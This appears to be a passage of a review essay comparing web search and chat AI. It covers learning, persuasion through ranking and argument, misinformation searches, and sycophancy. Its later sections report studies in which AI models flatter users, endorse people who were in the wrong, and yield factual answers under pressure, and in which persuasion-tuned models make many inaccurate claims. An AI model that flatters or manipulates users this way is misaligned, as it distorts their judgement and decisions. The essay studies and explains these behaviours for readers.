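Using search and chat side by side doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler gave 22 people an interface that combined web search with a chat system for health questions. Kilian (2025), in *Full Paper at CHIIR 2025*, reports that chat felt easy but often left people more confident even though their results were incorrect.

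### What people learn

A person can get the right answer and still learn little from it. Melumad and Yun (2025) tested this in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in *PNAS Nexus*. In a typical experiment, people used either ChatGPT or Google's links to learn about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice on it for a friend. Those who had used ChatGPT felt they had learned less deeply and put less of themselves into the advice. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and other people, who did not know which tool the writer had used, were less inclined to follow it.

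To test whether the difference arose only because ChatGPT gave people less material, Melumad and Yun showed both groups the same facts, either as one summary or spread over several linked pages. The summary still led to shallower knowledge. In another experiment everyone used Google, and those who read an AI Overview gained shallower knowledge than those who read the ordinary links. Adding web links to a chat system's answers did not remove the difference. Melumad and Yun argue that people who read separate pages learn more deeply because they have to work out for themselves how the facts fit together.

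Participants in these experiments estimated the depth of their own knowledge, and people may confuse effort with learning. The advice they wrote is better evidence because other people judged it, but it does not show how much the participants would have remembered a month later.

Students show a similar pattern. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people researched a question with ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but the search users seemed to explore the subject more deeply. It also describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged than before, but did worse on a test than students who studied in the traditional way.

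*From Search to Dialogue* reports results more favourable to conversational AI. In that experiment, 120 people did learning tasks with both ChatGPT and Google, and found ChatGPT more satisfying and pleasant to use. More satisfied people gave fewer "don't know" answers in a quiz and so scored higher, but this is a correlation, and understanding the material may have made them more satisfied. Both these results and Melumad and Yun's could be right, because a quiz tests something different from their task. A clear summary may help people pick up facts without preparing them well to explain a subject to somebody else.

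### Older models and paid participants

Chat saved people effort in most of these experiments. Its effect on their accuracy varied considerably with the form of the answer. When the system gave one definite answer, whether people were right usually depended on whether the system was. When it offered several possibilities from an incomplete description, people did much worse than the system could have done alone. They were not good at spotting errors, and noticed them mainly when they saw a warning on the screen or already doubted the system.

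Most of the participants were doing paid online work, which probably exaggerates some of these results. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) notes that such participants may put speed before accuracy. Someone paid a flat fee to choose a delivery van loses nothing by choosing the wrong one, and might check more if she were spending her own money. Bean and colleagues' participants weren't in pain or frightened, so they could have been either more or less careful than people who are. The tasks were also short, so people had little time to learn what a system tends to get wrong.

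Newer models make far fewer factual errors than the ones tested in these studies. Spatharioti and colleagues used models that were already old when their results came out, and Bean and colleagues used models from 2024. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered 98.3% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On a harder set it got 86.7%, compared with 58.5% for individual people. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that earlier chat systems had failed, but had to write most of their own because current systems could answer the old ones. The 47% in the vehicle experiment is therefore out of date as an estimate of how people would do now. If errors on everyday questions fall well below the 6% break-even point, people who accept every answer may do better than people who search.

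People may not notice the errors that conversational AI still makes. Someone who has had a hundred good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one, which will usually be good too.

Better models may not help their users as much as their test scores suggest. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* compared models that answered from retrieved documents, and found that a 70-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over an 8-billion-parameter one once people were using them. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyzed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help. GPT-4o alone did better than the people who used it, and a simulated rule for when to trust the model recovered only about 2.6 percentage points. The paper also shows mathematically that a more capable model can make the combined result less accurate,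 depending on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the model's and how the person combines the two.

Health advice from chatbots still had problems in 2026. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The test used written cases, so the errors were not caused by patients leaving things out. A model that asked the right questions and ended with one clear recommendation could probably avoid many of the problems in the conversations Bean and colleagues studied, but only a new trial with real people would show whether current systems do.

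The findings on learning are the most likely to hold as models become more accurate, because they don't depend on the model making errors. Melumad and Yun's participants learned less from a summary than from links containing the same facts, and a more accurate model would still have put those facts together for them.

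## Persuasion by ranking and persuasion by argument

People who look up a political candidate or a health scare may change their opinions as well as learn new facts. Search engines can influence them through ranking, which changes the pages they read, while chat systems can do so by arguing with them.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Informing someone means giving her relevant facts and leaving the conclusion to her. Persuading her means trying to change her mind or her choice. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses her judgement, for example by lying to her, hiding facts she would want to weigh, or exploiting a weakness. Search engines and conversational AI can both do all three, as the melatonin question shows.

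| | Search engine | Chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Puts the most useful pages first, whatever they conclude | Sets out what studies of nightly use have found, including where they disagree |
| Persuading | Shows a health agency's signed notice above the links, urging people to try therapy before pills | Argues openly for therapy before pills and answers the user's objections |
| Manipulating | Secretly moves pages about side effects to the fifth page of results | Tells a widow that her husband would have wanted her to take the pills |

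The boundaries between informing, persuading and manipulating are not sharp. A list of true facts can inform and persuade at once, and it becomes manipulative if whoever chose the facts meant to hide the other side. Intentions are also hard for outsiders to see. A ranking might favour one candidate because somebody at the search company wanted it to, or only because more websites link to her pages. Only the first case is persuasion, though readers may change their minds just as much in either.

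### What a ranking can do

A ranking affects opinions through what people see. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 32.5% of clicks went to the first result and 17.6% to the second. Let *c*ᵢ be the share of clicks that position *i* receives, and let *e*ᵢ be how far the page in that position moves a reader toward some view. The average push per click is then

push = Σ *c*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ

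Suppose one page moves its readers one point toward taking melatonin and another moves them one point away. With the favourable page first and the other second, they contribute a total of 0.325 − 0.176 = +0.149. If the search engine swaps them, the total becomes −0.149, even though neither page has changed. However, the search engine is limited to what other people have written, so it cannot move readers further than the most persuasive page would.

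Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results could sway voters in a 2015 article, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*. In their largest American experiment, 2,100 people chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. Few participants knew anything about either candidate. They read short biographies, said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, and then voted again. Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard at the top of the results, another saw pages favouring Abbott at the top, and a third saw a balanced order.

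Beforehand, between 45% and 48% of each group preferred Gillard. Afterwards, she was preferred by 70% of the group that saw pages favoring her first, 54% of the balanced group and 33% of the group that saw pages favoring Abbott first. To disguise the slant, the researchers had put a page favoring the other candidate in third place, and only 8.6% of the people with a slanted ranking showed any sign of noticing.

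Epstein and Robertson summarise such results with a figure they call vote manipulation power. If *x* people in the two slanted groups supported the favoured candidate before searching and *x*′ did afterwards, then

VMP = (*x*′ − *x*)/*x* = (961 − 701)/701 = 37.1%

The denominator includes only people who already supported the favoured candidate, about half of the participants in a two-way race. As a share of all 1,400 people in those groups, the gain was 18.6%, which is the better guide to how many votes would change.

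The choice of denominator matters even more for their experiment in India. During the 2014 general election, they recruited 2,150 undecided people who had not yet voted and showed each a ranking that favoured one of three candidates. The VMP was 10.6%, but the favoured candidates gained 77 votes, equal to 3.6% of the participants. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, makes the same correction and gets 2% to 4%, depending on the candidate. The Indian participants knew the politicians well and had already been exposed to a campaign, so their result is probably closer to what a slanted ranking would do in a real election.

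Zweig also objects that the VMP adds up groups pushed in opposite directions, when a real company would push everybody the same way. That is true, but combining the groups cancels out the effect of the pages themselves, which seem to have helped Gillard a little, since her support rose by about 6 points even with the balanced order. Zweig's objection to the most quoted figure, that rankings can shift up to 80% of some groups, is harder to answer. The figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment, one of many subgroups that Epstein and Robertson examined, and anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme result.

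The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung doubted that the experiments were realistic. In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), they pointed out that the researchers asked people for an opinion, told them to search and then asked again, so participants could reasonably assume that they were supposed to update their views. The rankings were also more lopsided than real ones, with the strongest pages for the other candidate on the fourth and fifth pages of results. But they were impressed that all 60 comparisons went in the predicted direction. They accepted that what people find in searches affects how they vote, and disputed only the size of the effect.

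Real voters may see a slanted ranking many times, which a single session can't capture. Epstein's group reports in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* that opinions shift further as people see more content with the same bias. But voters also hear from newspapers, friends and the other candidate, which may undo some of the effect.

### One answer instead of a list

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested direct answers with the same method. When a box above a balanced list of results named one candidate as better, the VMP was 38.6%, though only 119 people saw such a box. When the list already favored the same candidate, adding the box made no clear difference to votes, but people clicked on about a fifth fewer results.

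In another experiment, 1,138 Americans asked a simulated voice assistant about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the candidates in Australia's 2019 election. The VMP was 43.8% after one slanted answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. When the second of the six answers favoured the other candidate, the VMP fell to 50.0%.

These numbers are large partly because the participants knew almost nothing about the candidates beyond what the assistant told them. The researchers used nearly the same answers for both candidates and swapped the names. The promoted candidate always wanted closer ties with the United States, while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. An American who has just heard of both men, and believes the assistant, has a sensible reason to prefer the promoted candidate. The assistant influenced people by making claims, as a chat system does, but it could not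 reply to objections.

### Searching to check a false story

People can end up with false beliefs even when nobody has tampered with the ranking. Media literacy courses often tell people to search online when a news story looks doubtful. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They asked Americans to judge popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate the same articles.

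In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about the same when other people judged the articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had more time to respond.

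In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded what Google returned. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall, but people who saw only highly reliable news sites were no more likely to believe the articles than people who hadn't searched. The wording of the query seemed to matter. Of the searches that copied a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, but 63% of those that included "engineered" returned at least one.

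Aslett and colleagues call gaps in reliable coverage "data voids". A publisher can exploit one by coining a phrase that no careful journalist would use, so people who search for it find only the publisher and its imitators. However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to good or bad results, and people who paste a headline into a search engine may also be easier to convince.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last, though the effect was weaker when people had already judged the article. Searching therefore reduced under-reliance on true articles and increased over-reliance on false ones. Someone who reads mostly true news might still be better off searching. Searching also may not always make false stories more believable. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading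 videos less credible after searching.

### What an argument can do

A chat system can give reasons, answer objections and adapt to the person. Someone who reads a web page that advises against melatonin and thinks "but I only take a small dose" has to look for another page, but a chat system can answer that objection.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with AI change people's political views. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the effect as the difference in average final rating between people who had such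 a conversation and people who did not.

Some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, while its conversations moved them about 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. Part of the advantage of conversation may be quantity, since a 200-word message takes about a minute to read and contains far fewer arguments than a nine-minute discussion.

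Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining an estimated 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably about the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chat system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, but it helped the leading companies' models much less.

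The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about AI tailoring propaganda to individuals.

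The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. But the researchers varied the instructions and the training, not the number of claims directly, so something that tends to accompany claims, such as a more authoritative tone, may explain part of the effect.

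When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Across all the experiments, automated checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. These combinations produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the models made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

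The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A system that made only true claims might therefore be just as persuasive, if it could find enough of them.

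Conversation alone doesn't explain AI's persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ordinary people in live text chats shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points, less than the 200-word messages did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. People who had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament managed 7.2 points, and AI beat them by 5.6. AI has the advantage of being able to produce a relevant fact in seconds, whatever the other person brings up.

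A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations made people more likely to act, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Telling a model to give information raised support for a petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but was no better at getting people to sign.

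### Voters and believers in conspiracies

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in an upcoming election. They did this before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. This is a harder test of persuasion than asking Americans about Australian politicians, because most participants had probably already heard a good deal about the candidates.

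However, Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. Knowing this may have put them on their guard, in which case an AI that hid its aim would be more persuasive, or it may have made them listen more patiently than they would at home. Nature Asia also quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that a model may have more information about one side than the other and so spread "uneven inaccuracies", even if instructed to be truthful.

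AI can also persuade people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Accuracy was less of a problem here, probably because true claims are easier to use when arguing against a false belief. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

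In a follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief about equally in both groups. This fits Li and Aral's finding that an AI label hardly changes how much people trust a text, and suggests that the arguments mattered more than any special faith in machines.

A believer who searches for a phrase used mainly by supporters of her theory may find only pages that agree with her. These experiments show that a chat system can rebut the claim in such a data void, even if no reliable page uses the phrase. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, however, the system argued against the theory because the researchers had told it to. A model with the opposite instructions could presumably have argued for it.

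### Does chat persuade more than search?

A conversation persuades people more than a static message, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare either with a page of search results, so their study doesn't show whether chat systems persuade people more than search engines do. The 200-word messages argued for one side, and their readers had nothing else to look at. A results page might persuade people less than such a message, because it usually includes pages that disagree with one another. It might also persuade them more, because people can spend much longer reading and may find a newspaper they already trust.

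Their results aren't directly comparable to Epstein and Robertson's either. A ten-point shift on a scale of agreement with a policy is not the same as a 10% change in votes, and opinions about an unknown politician are easier to change than opinions about immigration.

Whether conversation persuades better than a single message is not quite settled. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants, so their evidence is stronger, but the benefit of conversation may depend on how much information it adds.

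The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared chat and search directly in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. About half used a chat system (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research, so the two topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

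Both the chat and search groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. Research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the estimated difference between chat and search was only 0.02. However, the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference. The 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so chat could plausibly have been about a third less effective than search or 50% more effective. Chat users took an average of 18 minutes, about two minutes less than search users.

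Participants' opinions changed as well as their knowledge. After researching a topic, they agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount with chat as with search. A system can therefore change people's views even when no one has instructed it to, perhaps because the facts participants found seemed to favour one side.

One difference between this result and Hackenburg and colleagues' is the instructions the chat systems received. The institute's main comparison used ordinary chat systems, which were not told to argue for a position. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) also suggests that instructions matter. In its shopping experiment, a chat system that only placed sponsored products first sold about as many of them as a search engine that did the same, while a chat system told to persuade sold nearly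 three times as many.

But instructions can't be the whole explanation. Luettgau and colleagues also told GPT-4o, in an experiment, either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to belief in true and false statements. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other experiments, because the researchers measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement toward the side the model was arguing for. Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people got better or worse at telling true statements from false ones, and if the model pushed some people one way and some the other, the effects may have cancelled out. A model can also change people's opinions of a policy without changing which facts they believe, by persuading them that some of those facts matter more.

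Users' willingness to engage may matter as much as instructions. Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI. Their participants averaged seven turns when two would have earned the basic fee, which suggests some interest, but they had already set aside the time. A ranking requires much less effort from users, who only have to search, as they would anyway, and click on a result near the top.

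How many minds each system changes also depends on how many people use it. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey after the UK's 2024 election, 29% of eligible voters said they had used internet search to find out about politics in the previous four weeks, and 9% said they had used a chatbot. At those rates, chatbots would have had to change their users' minds about three times as often as search engines to change as many minds overall. Chatbots have many more users now, so they would need a smaller advantage. However, most of those users are talking to a chatbot that hasn't been instructed to persuade them, though they can't normally see its instructions to check.

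## Agreement and attachment over a long conversation

People who consult a search engine or a chat system may come away more convinced of what they already believed. In search, this happens mainly because people choose words that bring up pages they already agree with. In chat, it can also happen because the system agrees with them.

### Questions that select their own answers

Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her might search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". The search engine matches her words and returns pages about risks. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this pattern with 9,906 people.

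The researchers first asked people what they believed about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way, and these tended to match the person's existing belief. The correlations between belief and search terms were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24, but reached 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had picked their words to confirm what they thought, so most people probably slant their searches without meaning to.

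Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrases they had searched for. The difference disappeared when the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results, which suggests that the pages changed people's minds, not the phrase itself. The searches also affected behaviour. Of the students who searched for caffeine's benefits, 52% chose a caffeinated drink to take home over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

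In a separate experiment, 774 people read answers that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had given to the same one-sided phrases. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but people's beliefs still leaned towards the view in the phrase. On nuclear energy, the gap between the two groups was 0.50 standard deviations, much smaller than the 1.39 for Google. The gap was larger than Google's on crime rates (0.53 against 0.29) and about the same on petrol prices.

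Searching a second time didn't reduce the influence of people's earlier beliefs either. Broader answers had more effect. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two versions of a chatbot how age affects thinking. One gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered several perspectives. People who got the broader answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing, and they found the answer just as useful and relevant. This shows that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they make beliefs more accurate.

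Narrow search terms also explain only part of why beliefs persist. When 751 people researched caffeine, each extra point of belief beforehand was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards among those who chose their own search terms, and still with 0.55 among those who had to use a balanced one.

### Asking a system that talks back

People may also ask more one-sided questions when they are holding a conversation. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as student debt, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, some used a chat system based on GPT-4, and some used the same chat system with references. All three drew on the same 47 documents about each topic. The researchers measured how far people's queries favoured their own side:

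confirmatory querying = (queries for own view − queries against it) / all queries

The average was 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with chat and 16.2% with chat plus references, so adding references made little difference. Since people made about three and a half queries each, the chat users asked roughly half a question more for their own side than against it.

The chat users' opinions did not become more extreme, and their essays were no more one-sided than the search users' essays. But when everyone read two new articles, one from each side, the chat users favoured the article that matched their views more strongly than the search users did. On a five-point scale, the gap in agreement between the two articles was 0.80 for search users, 1.79 for chat users and 1.89 for chat users with references. This is fairly weak evidence that chat polarises people, because each group had only about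 40 people and the effect did not appear in their opinions or essays on the topic itself.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased the chat system's documents and instructions toward or against each user's view. They recruited 148 new people and compared them with the 75 chat users from the first experiment.

| | System shared the user's view | Neutral system | System opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
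| Confirmatory querying | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Essay's lean toward the user's view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Opinion shift toward the user's view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A system that shared people's views led them to ask for more information that agreed with them. One that opposed their views made their essays more balanced, but not their questions. People noticed the bias of the system that opposed them, but they rated the one that agreed with them as hardly more biased than the neutral one.

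### How training for approval produces agreement

Sharma and colleagues had to build a system that shared the user's opinions, but ordinary chat systems tend to do so anyway. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A likely cause is the training stage in which developers use people's ratings.

The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* so that

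P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The developer then adjusts the chat model until it writes answers that score highly.

Suppose the raters care mostly about accuracy but also slightly prefer to hear that they are right. The reward model learns only from their choices, so it gives credit for both, perhaps 3 points for seeming accurate and 1 for agreeing. If a rater can see that the agreeable answer is wrong, the accurate one wins by 3 points to 1. If she can't tell which is right, both get the 3 points for seeming accurate, and the extra point for agreeing makes the agreeable answer win 73% of the time (1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73). Over many thousands of comparisons, this slight preference is enough to push the model toward agreement wherever mistakes are hard to see.

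*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites research which found that people's ratings can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. It is harder to show how much of today's sycophancy comes from ratings, because companies also train against it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the system too flattering.

Naveed and Fain also provide some of the newest measurements. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with its ordinary settings and with different instructions. On a set of contested questions, the ordinary version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version told to put accuracy before agreement. In another test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answers to factual questions. The ordinary version was right 59.6% of the time,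 compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for a version told to agree. A larger model might resist pressure better, but a few paragraphs of instructions evidently make a big difference.

Models don't seem to be getting more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

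### What agreement does to people

The effects on users are clearest in personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

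In one experiment, 800 people each spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own life with a chat system that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got endorsement felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in experiments with imagined conflicts, and telling people that a human had written the response did not change those effects.

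However, the other system disapproved, so the difference could come from flattery making people more certain, criticism making them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral comparison, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also rated themselves further above average in intelligence and empathy after talking to an agreeable chatbot. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts changed people's attitudes, whereas their validation made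 the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped validating people could therefore still mislead them by choosing facts that suit their views.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Imagine a game in which a player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She guesses "numbers that rise by two", but the rule is "any even numbers". If *h* is her guess and *h*′ is the real rule, a new example *d* should change her relative confidence in them as follows:

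P(*h* | *d*) / P(*h*′ | *d*) = [P(*d* | *h*) / P(*d* | *h*′)] × [P(*h*) / P(*h*′)]

If the chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12, she becomes surer that the numbers must rise by two, because a random example would be much more likely to do so if that were the rule. But the chatbot picked the example to fit her guess, so it gives her no evidence about which rule is right. The numbers 2, 8, 14 would have shown her that she was wrong.

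Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play this game with GPT-5.1. Of those who used the model with its ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. When the researchers told the model to praise people's thinking, without telling it which numbers to choose, 11.8% found the rule. Again, the model's choice of evidence seems to have done more harm than its praise.

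The player goes wrong because she assumes the examples are a fair sample. Someone who expects a chat system to take her side can allow for that, and Conlon and Schwardmann found signs that people do. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included how to invest money and how much to share with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning and then decided, in some cases after talking to a chat system. The ordinary system gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would drive people further apart.

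A chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people's views together less, but it didn't push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn how much flattery to expect and discount it, so only unusual amounts mislead them. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings, which fits this explanation. But people may find it easier to discount flattery about an investment in an experiment than about a quarrel with a friend, where they badly want to be right. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, standard models had no effect on attitudes, while chatbots told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

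### Do people want more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. Other experiments suggest that this preference has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic version of the AI less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, 200 people discussed policies with a chat system and 198 others got feedback on emails. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. However, extra flattery did not improve the system's ratings.

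One possible explanation for these results is that people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as most users want. If so, companies would gain little by making them more flattering but could lose some goodwill by making them much less so. Disagreement only worsened how people felt about the system. The accuracy-first version still changed opinions about as often as the others and led to emails of about the same quality.

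Telling people about sycophancy may not protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Some people notice sycophancy without a label. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which some ChatGPT users complained that they could no longer trust its opinion of anything, while others valued the validation and felt that it had helped their mental health.

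### Warmth, personality and memory

A system can be friendly without agreeing, so researchers have also tested warmth on its own. In Yazan and colleagues' 2025 survey, people who used both ChatGPT and Google every day rated ChatGPT 3.97 out of 5 for human-likeness and 4.30 for trustworthiness, while people who used only Google daily rated it 3.03 and 3.47. Daily users of both were also more willing to choose ChatGPT for its human-likeness despite the risk of misleading information. As with the earlier surveys, it is unclear whether the trust or the impression of human-likeness came first.

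Experiments have found weaker effects. Cheng and colleagues gave people the same advice in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had only a modest effect on trust, and no detectable effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how willing they were to return.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth together with personalisation. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city whose experts wanted to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Everyone got the same arguments, but for some people the chatbot added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments with analogies from their job or hobbies.

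The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal analogies made the chatbot less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Perhaps the emojis seemed unprofessional and the analogies diluted the arguments, but the experiment didn't test this. Neither feature detectably changed trust or reliance. With every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had likewise found that information about the user added very little to a model's persuasiveness.

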